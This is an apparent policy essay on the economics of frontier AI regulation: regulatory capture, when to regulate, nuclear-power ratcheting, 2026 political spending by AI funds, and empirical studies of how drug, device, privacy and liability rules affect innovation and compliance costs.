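which is positive only if the regulator is right more than 40% of the time. Inspectors' salaries and delays to useful products would raise that figure.

Likewise, evidence that regulators are ignorant or biased doesn't show that an unregulated market would do better, and Demsetz didn't assume it would.

### Rules that serve the firms they govern

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, by giving politicians votes and money in return. A cash subsidy would attract new firms that share it, so an industry does better to ask the government to keep new firms out. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of half that would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it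 with every newcomer.

Stigler also points to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. He gives trucking as another example. Regulators received more than 5,000 applications for interstate trucking licences each year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling even as they hauled far more freight. Voters tolerate this because each loses too little to make studying trucking policy worthwhile, while the truckers have a great deal at stake.

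Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, think Stigler overstated his case. Within about a decade of his paper, Congress had deregulated airlines and trucking, and it had also passed environmental laws that industry fought hard. Stigler found that states with longer rail journeys allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways, which competed with trucks mainly over short distances, had influenced the limits. But states with long rail journeys may also have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so legislators who cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern.

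A rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, which may improve health on balance, although big companies can bear its costs much more easily than small ones. If an AI law costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million.

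### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture. Many people made similar accusations online after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Johnston collected more than 10,000 of their posts and found that many came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. He had picked accounts that were promoting the accusations, so his sample can't show how many independent people agreed with them, and the accusers' motives don't make the accusations false.

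Alexander replied in October 2026 that the story of a corporate plot is clearly false, because people outside the big companies are just as worried as people inside them, and several insiders risked large sums to say so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed nine years later.

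This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to make money, but weaker evidence against Stigler's theory, which doesn't require anyone to lie. An executive who sincerely fears extinction may still prefer the safety rule that burdens rivals most. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between sincere and self-interested supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that favoured bans on selling alcohol on Sundays.

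The provisions of a bill are therefore more informative than the biographies of its supporters.

| Question about a rule | Suggests capture | Suggests real concern about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | Existing companies and their models | Developers too small to cause a catastrophe |
| Who pays? | Mainly new entrants | Mainly the companies that asked for the rule |
| Who does the checking? | People the companies can choose and dismiss | Outsiders with independent access |
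| What do supporters get in return? | Protection from lawsuits or stricter laws | Nothing of commercial value |

Most frontier bills look reasonably good when judged by whom they exempt. A threshold of 10^26 operations, like the one in the failed Utah bill, exempts nearly every start-up, so it would be a poor way to keep them out. That counts against a plot by the largest developers. The test isn't conclusive, though, because Stigler found that politics often favours small firms. For example, the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily needs, while the largest got only 3.8%.

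Approval before release deserves more suspicion, because an agency that has to approve every model could keep newcomers waiting as the airline board did. Such delays can happen even without a statute. In an extract in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis complains that the government's informal security reviews can hold up a model with little explanation. A start-up with an open model may not survive a delay that a rich company can.

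Requests for legal immunity are another warning sign. Leicht says accelerationists who backed "deployment-focused regulation" in Illinois actually wanted liability shields. By contrast, Anthropic's offer to admit permanent evaluators gives it no obvious protection. OpenAI's president and Anthropic are also funding opposite sides of the fight over regulation, so the industry's lobbying is hard to describe as one scheme.

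Regulatory capture should worry safety advocates as well as people who care about competition. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation hadn't thought much about how capture might make extinction more likely. An agency that came to share the companies' outlook could approve a dangerous model, and its approval would reassure everyone else.

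### Acting early or waiting

Even officials with no ties to the industry have to decide what to regulate before they know how a technology will turn out. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

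Dean Ball mostly favors waiting to regulate, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He fears that early rules would target the wrong problem and then prove hard to remove. Congress might concentrate on rogue AI, for example, when the greater danger was a company worth $50 trillion. If rules written for rogue AI made it harder to publish open models, they would weaken a possible check on that company. Ball admitted that open models might turn out to be terrible, which was part of his point about how little anyone knows.

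Ball does make exceptions. He opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later because the abilities of new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He was willing to support small steps as evidence came in, but not ambitious ones.

The economist Anton Korinek warned of the opposite danger in July 2026, when he wrote that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He was introducing *We Must Act Now*, a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) coordinated. He said that societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Korinek had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March, according to The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*.

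Korinek and Ball disagree less than their slogans suggest. The statement is mainly about jobs and economic institutions, and it names no specific policies, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. Korinek worries that no policies will be ready when the change comes, while Ball worries about being stuck with the wrong ones.

A hypothetical rule shows how both worries affect the decision. The rule costs $2 billion a year and has an even chance of addressing the right danger. If it does, it prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, and otherwise it prevents none. After five years everyone learns whether it addresses the right danger. The table gives each policy's expected loss relative to the policy a government would choose if it knew the answer from the start.

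| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Wait five years, then adopt the rule if it would work | $7.5 billion |
| Wait five years, then take three more to build an agency | $12 billion |
| Act now, with a rule that ends after five years unless it works | $5 billion |
| Act now, with a rule that lasts 30 years even if it fails | $30 billion |

In this invented example, accounting for Korinek's warning raises the cost of waiting from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, and accounting for Ball's raises the cost of acting early from $5 billion to $30 billion. Acting early is best if the government can drop a failed rule and worst if it can't. The case for acting early would be stronger if the harm were too large to recover from.

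Collingridge's own remedies were mostly ways to avoid being locked into a decision. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping other technical options open and making decisions easy to correct. *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to AI and argues that governments should start building the capacity to govern it now, because doing so takes a long time. Hiring people who can test models doesn't commit a government to any particular rule, and the government will be right more often when it does make one.

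The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have managed some poorly understood risks well when a few competent organisations ran the dangerous systems, as in civil aviation. They have done worse with diffuse technologies that people use in many ways. Frontier AI resembles both, since few companies build it but hundreds of millions of people use it. That favours rules for developers over rules for users, at least until developers publish their models' weights.

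### How rules accumulate: the case of nuclear power

Ball's fear of rules that outlast their usefulness has a precedent in American nuclear power. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled reactor construction costs in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), using 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, costs rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to $1,800–2,500. Most reactors finished after the accident cost between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt.

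In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, blamed "regulatory ratcheting" for making plants slower and more expensive to build. Regulators kept adding requirements and rarely removed any. Cohen reported that between the early and late 1970s the rules increased the steel needed for a plant of a given size by 41% and the concrete by 27%. Construction time rose from 42 months in 1967 to 70 months in 1980. New requirements also applied to half-built plants, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

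Officials might behave like this because the public will blame them for an accident at a plant they approved, but rarely for one that was never built.

Other researchers think regulation explains only part of the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributes more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only some of that. Regulation may still have raised the soft costs, since inspections and paperwork create a lot of extra work for engineers and supervisors.

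Cohen's theory does not explain the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia as well. The owners expected them to cost $14 billion and to open in 2016 and 2017. They cost more than $30 billion and opened in 2023 and 2024, although a reformed licensing system was supposed to settle most safety questions before construction. Lovering and colleagues found that costs fell in South Korea, which also has a nuclear regulator but built the same designs repeatedly. Regulation probably made American reactors much more expensive, but poor management and a lack of practice seem to have raised costs too.

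The rules may also have led to deaths. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island at zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, slightly more than three times Chernobyl's projected total. If strict rules led utilities to burn coal instead, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented. But the article attributes nuclear power's good record largely to backup systems, training and close monitoring, which are the sort of thing regulators demand, so we can't assume the record would be as good without the rules.

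The lesson for AI is limited because builders pay for safety again at every reactor, whereas a developer can test a model once and then sell it to millions of people. Changing requirements halfway through a project might do similar damage in AI.

Rules don't always accumulate, either. Congress abolished the airline board Stigler wrote about in the 1980s, and the European Union has postponed its requirements for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). But the EU acted before those requirements applied, and rules may be harder to remove once auditors and compliance staff depend on them for work.

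### Why refusing all rules might bring harsher ones

Some people who share these doubts about regulation still want a little of it, as insurance against a government takeover. The economist Tyler Cowen made this case in March 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance*. He trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration, but he thinks that if the federal government feels it has no control, "it will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants permanent, moderate interference that does some good for safety and makes officials feel in control.

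Let *T* be the cost of a government takeover and *c* the cost of modest rules. On Cowen's view the rules are worth having, even if they do nothing for safety, when

(chance of takeover without rules − chance with rules) × T > c

If a takeover would cost $2 trillion, rules that cut its probability from 10% to 8% are worth $40 billion. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that modest rules make a takeover less likely. If AI rules would keep tightening as nuclear rules did, modest rules would give officials a base for expanding their control and could make a takeover more likely.

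Leicht, writing in spring 2026, makes a political version of the argument. He argues that accelerationists give up their influence over the content of the rules by insisting that none are needed, while careless companies will cause harm that turns the public against AI. He expects the accelerationist position to collapse around the 2028 presidential election, when moderate politicians with no record of managing the risks will rush to adopt whatever policies others have prepared. He advises accelerationists to help pass a broader law in 2027 that their allies can defend in public, with independent oversight and help for workers.

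Ball has also described what a government can do to an AI company without any new law. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, he recounts how Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump administration officials expanded the contract in July 2025, but later that year one of them decided the restrictions were too onerous. When Anthropic wouldn't drop them, the Pentagon cancelled the contract and declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for companies like China's Huawei. This is a good example of a lunge, but safety rules, such as a law on testing for dangerous capabilities, wouldn't have prevented it, because the two sides were fighting over how the government could use AI.

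Pethokoukis answered Leicht in *Regulate AI now—or else?*, published in Faster, Please!. He conceded that the polls were bad for AI and that only 35% of voters in Virginia would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, but he still saw a case for "keeping calm". Where he wants rules, as for security problems with Chinese models, he would limit them to particular uses such as government systems and sensitive data. The AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni agreed in an interview with Schlott that AI needs regulation, but he was "terrified" of what frightened voters and cynical politicians would do with a technology they don't understand.

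This reply has some force, because public anger is not evidence that a rule would work. It may not even be possible to calm voters the way Leicht hopes, since audits of frontier models do not affect electricity bills.

Cowen stressed the danger of too much regulation in a post on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes reports that he thought AI could stay lightly regulated for now, since much of the American economy becomes overregulated once regulation begins. Overregulation, he wrote, "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He gave no data for this. He had also signed *We Must Act Now* that summer, according to *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026), though that statement committed him to very little.

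Cowen's two posts are compatible if light regulation includes the modest interference he recommended in March. But there is still tension between them, because if rules nearly always grow, that interference will grow too. In October, Cowen also treats too little regulation now and too much later as errors that offset each other. That may be true of compliance costs, but strict rules in 2050 can't make up for a catastrophe in 2028.

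### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Each side can find support in the American record. In 2025 accelerationists asked Congress to block state AI regulation but proposed no federal rules to replace it, and the Senate rejected this by 99 to 1. In February 2026 the White House killed the Utah disclosure bill. By that spring there was neither a moratorium nor substantive federal regulation, and Leicht called the result a draw. By December, Congress was considering three bills much stronger than Utah's.

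That is roughly what Leicht predicted, though it happened faster than he expected. The June export controls on Anthropic's models also look a lot like Cowen's lunge, because the Commerce Department imposed them without any new law.

However, Mythos and the Hugging Face incident happened in the same period, and they would have alarmed politicians even if Utah had passed its bill. California's experience also points the other way, since its governor vetoed the strict SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Illinois then went further than California by requiring annual audits, which is the growth in regulation that Cowen expects. None of the three federal bills had become law by 4 December, so Leicht's forecast of harsh legislation has not yet come true.

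The accelerationists' largest investment in preventing regulation was Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with around $100 million. It copied a cryptocurrency fund that had spent heavily to defeat a few critics, which frightened the rest of Congress. A rival network, Public First, soon formed to support candidates who wanted stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
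|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's record looks less impressive given where it spent the money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of its general-election money went to safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election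 races.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money didn't secure a vote against regulation. OpenAI's employees were so unhappy about the campaign that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned gift of another $25 million. Leicht had warned that attacking a moderate like Bores would raise money and sympathy for the other side.

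In the final weeks before the November election, funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the election as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors, but it also mentions national conditions that were strongly against Republicans, who lost in Texas too. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency funds had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That count combines the two industries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI money.

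There is little sign that the spending frightened politicians away from regulation. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, benefited from more than $2 million of Leading the Future's advertising and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, wants federal guardrails. Candidates who had written state AI laws in Colorado and California won House seats with Public First's help. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

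Allies in safe seats may still help block a law. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes, so its opponents need only 41 senators, and those from safe seats count as much as any others. But the Commerce Department didn't need a vote in Congress for its export controls in June, so an industry that blocks legislation could still face that kind of intervention.

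## What regulation has done to innovation in practice

Economists have measured what regulation does to innovation in several other industries, usually by comparing firms or products that a rule covered with similar ones it didn't. Some rules seem to have cut the number of new products by more than half. Others did little harm, and a few may have helped. None of these industries is much like frontier AI, so the reasons the effects differed matter more than any single figure.

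### Waiting for approval

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by the economist Sam Peltzman (1973), studied a law that Congress passed in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. Companies already had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The new law also made them prove that it worked, removed the FDA's 180-day deadline for objecting, and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

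Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate the law's effect, Peltzman measured how closely the number of new drugs had followed the size of the drug market before 1962 and projected that relationship forward. The projection gave about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He then weighed the value of the lost drugs against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the law, on balance, hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs.

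Peltzman's projection uses only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. A comparison with Britain is more convincing. The United States got 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but 48% fewer in 1966–71, which a worldwide shortage of discoveries can't explain. But Peltzman's article doesn't cover safety, so his tax figure leaves out the benefit of any second thalidomide disaster the law prevented.

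Looser rules don't always bring more innovation either. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the same question, finds that easier approval of generic drugs lowered prices but discouraged companies from inventing new drugs, though consumers still benefited overall. It also finds enormous net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020.

Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to market spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed. She estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, which suggests that the delay does not come mainly from regulators needing time to understand it. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the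 Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern distinguishes uncertainty about how a device works from uncertainty about what an application should contain. If uncertainty about applications causes most of the delay, a regulator could shorten it by publishing clear instructions, without lowering its standards.

The best recent evidence comes from cases where the FDA relaxed its rules. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of medical device that the agency moved to a less strict category with similar types that it did not move. In one survey, mostly young companies spent an average of $75 million per device in the strictest category, which usually requires clinical evidence, and $24 million in the middle one. After device types moved from the strictest category to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315%, and small, inexperienced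 firms gained the most. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

When the FDA moved medical devices from the middle regulatory category to the lowest, innovation increased only modestly, but serious harm fell. Rogers argues that companies had more reason to fear lawsuits after the change, because they could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's requirements. Safety improved mainly at large firms, which is consistent with the judgment-proof problem, in which firms too small to pay large damages have less reason to fear lawsuits.

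Rogers studied established products, such as soft contact lenses, whose dangers doctors and manufacturers already understood. He warns that relaxing the rules earlier, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase the risk.

The benefits of a strict approval system can also outweigh its drawbacks. Grennan and Town (2015) compared European and American rules for medical devices in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. The stricter American tests delayed products but gave doctors and patients useful information about them. In their model, the American level of testing was close to optimal, and Europe would have benefited from more testing. The number of products missing from the market is therefore not enough to show that a rule was a mistake.

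### Rules that cover everyone

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to any firm that handles the personal data of EU residents. Regulators can fine a violator up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also meant fewer hits. The paper estimates that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

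Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed most of the missing apps. Google was carrying out its first big purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, showed no comparable drop. It lost about 10% of its apps over the following quarters, after losing 8% beforehand.

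Apple's store isn't a perfect comparison, because Apple charged developers $99 a year and had always cleared out old apps, so it had fewer neglected ones to lose. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, while one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law probably drove out many apps, but blaming it for the loss of a third of them is hard to defend.

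Venture capital also fell. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology firms in Europe, the United States and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), European firms got 26.1% fewer deals a month than if they had kept pace with American ones. The gap was about 31% for firms that relied heavily on data and 30% for those under three years old.

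Comparing Europe with America can exaggerate the loss, because a deal that moves from Berlin to Boston lowers one total and raises the other. If each market started with 100 deals and 15 moved, Europe would have 85 and America 115. Europe would then have 26% fewer deals than America, even though the combined total hadn't changed. The three economists found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, so diversion to America is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, later found that American investors in particular had pulled back from the EU, and some of their money may have stayed in America.

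The timing suggests that uncertainty caused part of the decline. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports that most of the decline came after the law took effect in 2018, and much less after its adoption in 2016. The decline was also larger in the first six months than in the next six. Jia suggested that investors held back partly because nobody knew what would count as compliance and authorities in different member states might enforce the law differently.

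### Rules that begin at a certain size

Exempting small firms from a regulation can protect them, but a firm may then try to stay small. Once French employers have 50 workers, their extra duties include setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. An unusually large number of French firms stop just short of 50 workers.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used the threshold to measure the effect on patents. Firms just below it were less likely to innovate. This is weak evidence on its own, because such firms might differ from others in many ways, so the economists also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. French firms generally innovated more, but those just under the threshold, where growth would have brought the extra duties, responded much less.

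Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, lowering annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates come from a model of the whole economy, so they are less certain than the pattern around the 50-employee threshold. The rules reduced only minor improvements, with no measurable loss of radical inventions. A breakthrough can take a firm so far past the threshold that the gains from growth far exceed the cost of a works council.

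### When liability makes suppliers leave

Lawsuits can reduce innovation too. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Its patients sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied the plastic. Other suppliers saw that they might be sued too. Implants brought them only a small part of their revenue, and an increasing number stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

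Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy from other suppliers. Galasso and Luo valued the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, not counting injuries the missing implants might have caused. Congress exempted suppliers from liability in 1998, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

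A frontier AI developer is in a similar position to DuPont. It sells a general-purpose product to thousands of smaller companies, many of which couldn't pay for a serious accident. If courts held the developer liable for harm caused by any medical app built on its model, it might refuse to serve medical start-ups at all. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen. Liability only for catastrophes would be less likely to have this effect, because refusing to serve a particular industry wouldn't remove much of the risk.

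The implant case isn't typical. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies in which greater liability went with more innovation. In one, large American manufacturers that paid more for liability insurance also spent more on research. In the other, their own, states that protected doctors from malpractice suits ended up with fewer patents for medical devices. They argue that the threat of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to invent safer products. Another paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, finds that firms launched fewer devices in categories that attracted lawsuits but didn't patent less. Liability's effect on innovation seems to depend largely on whether a company can make its product safer or can only stop selling it.

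### Can strict rules encourage innovation?

In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules could prompt firms to find better ways of working, and that the savings might exceed the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that regulation leads to more innovation of some kind, such as cleaner engines. The strong version is that regulation makes firms more productive overall.

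Defenders of the strong version have to explain why a firm would need a law to make it save money. Managers do overlook good ideas, but a regulator would have to be lucky or very well informed to point them to the right ones. The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive, with results that vary depending on whether researchers study firms, industries or countries. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined 103 publications on the subject and noted how little economists agreed about it. One study that Galasso and Luo cite found that American environmental rules increased spending on research but not necessarily the number of successful patent applications.

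In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) relies on this literature to argue that AI rules wouldn't hold back innovation. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but two successful newcomers don't show that the rules made the car industry as a whole more productive. A 2017 review he cites supports him better. It concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is good evidence against predictions of ruin but doesn't show that regulation pays for itself.

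The weak version is more relevant to AI, since safety-focused people mainly want inventions that make AI safer. A medical scandal shows how safety inventions can come about. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for radiation safety then more than doubled relative to patents for other features of the same kinds of machine. Some of the inventions were simple alarms. Others revived a long-shelved method of building images, which was slower but needed much less radiation.

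No new law caused this. Patients and doctors became more worried, and hospitals replaced their scanners sooner. The market worked because the people in danger were the hospitals' own patients. A hospital that buys an AI model has less reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop the model from helping a stranger attack a power station. A testing requirement could create some of the missing demand for those safeguards.

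The effect also depends on what engineers can do. In Galasso and Luo's model, worry about safety increases total innovation if products are much less safe than current science allows. If products are already about as safe as anyone can make them, firms just develop fewer risky ones. AI developers could probably do a lot more to contain their agents during tests, so rules about containment might lead to a lot of innovation. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so a rule requiring it would at first act more like a ban.

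### What AI laws cost

Published estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws vary widely, partly because the laws cover different things. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would pay €6,000–7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, and perhaps another €3,000–7,500 to have it checked. The average system cost about €170,000, so the total would be 5–9% of its price. These figures are for systems like hiring software and are of little use for estimating the cost of regulating frontier models.

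Officials expected a Californian rule requiring businesses to assess privacy risks to take 120 hours of work in the first year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, got much higher figures by asking language models to imagine that they were compliance officers. Two of them, Claude and Grok, estimated 400–580 hours. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* used the same method to estimate that AB 1018, a Californian bill on automated decisions, would cost each firm $2–6 million over ten years. Official estimates may well be too low, but chatbots' answers aren't good evidence of the size of the shortfall. The complaint that AB 1018 is too broad has better support, since California's water board warned that the bill could apply to Excel workbooks.

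Frontier laws affect far fewer companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the same developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Both laws set a computing power threshold and count a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about a draft of the California bill, estimates that a training run that reaches the computing threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars.

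Paperwork is a minor expense compared with training a large AI model. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, cites an estimate that a US Commerce Department rule on AI reporting would take each business up to 1,140 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $171,000, or about 0.2% of an $80 million training run. Scott Alexander similarly suggested that safety testing might add only a thousandth to a developer's costs. But in a passage that Strange Loop Canon quotes, he acknowledged that people at AI companies had told him most of the burden would come from complexity and staff.

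A rough calculation shows how much company size matters. Suppose a law leads a developer to employ 50 safety staff at $1 million each, including their computing power, and to pay an outside auditor $10 million. This full programme costs $60 million a year. A minimal programme, with two staff at $300,000 each and a $400,000 audit, costs $1 million. The spending figures in the table are also assumptions.

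| | Yearly spending | Full programme | Minimal programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | $20 billion | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| Developer just above the revenue threshold | $1 billion | 6% | 0.1% |
| 20-person start-up | $8 million | 750% | 12.5% |

The full programme would take a very small share of the large developer's budget, while even the minimal one would take an eighth of the start-up's. Exempting small companies therefore removes most of the burden, and it sacrifices little safety as long as training a dangerous model costs far more than a start-up can spend.

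Only the developer in the middle row might behave like a French firm with 49 workers, because a 6% cost is a strong reason to stay under the threshold. A smaller company would probably need a smaller team, though, and ten staff and a $5 million audit would cost it 1.5%. A company whose revenue is growing quickly would also lose more by holding back sales than by complying, so the threshold should matter mostly to developers that have stopped growing.

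The table leaves out delay, which could easily cost more than everything in it. A developer that spends $20 billion a year spends about $55 million a day. If safety rules slowed the whole company by a little over one day a year, the delay would cost as much as the full programme. So Krishnan's complaint that compliance slows an organisation down is more serious than any argument about auditors' fees.

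Delay is also the main difference between disclosure and approval. A company can write a safety report while it finishes a model, but it can't sell a model that is waiting for a licence. If a model stays near the frontier for six months, a one-month wait uses up a sixth of its most valuable period. A seven-month wait, equal to the extra delay Stern found for pioneering devices, would keep the model off the market until it was no longer near the frontier.

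Many similar laws could add to the cost. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, published in October 2026, the economist Patrick McLaughlin compared separate state rules for AI to the tolls on the medieval Rhine. If ten states each required a separate $10 million audit, the full programme would cost $150 million, which is still under 1% of the large developer's spending but 15% of the middle one's. That is close to the worst case, because a developer could often use the same safety plan and test results for several laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, points out that state and foreign laws share their main priorities.

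### How much of this applies to frontier developers

The GDPR studies are weak evidence about the effects of targeted safety rules, because the GDPR did most of its damage to small and young firms, which frontier laws exempt. The studies give more reason to worry about broader AI laws such as AB 1018, which would cover thousands of ordinary businesses and leave many of them unsure whether they had complied.

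The drug and device studies are more relevant to a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act. They give good reason to expect that requiring approval before release would delay products and hurt newcomers most. Their estimates of the size of these effects don't apply to AI, because a clinical trial can take years and a test of an AI model might take weeks. Rogers's finding that regulators could safely relax their rules doesn't apply either, because it concerned products that people already understood, and frontier models are still poorly understood.

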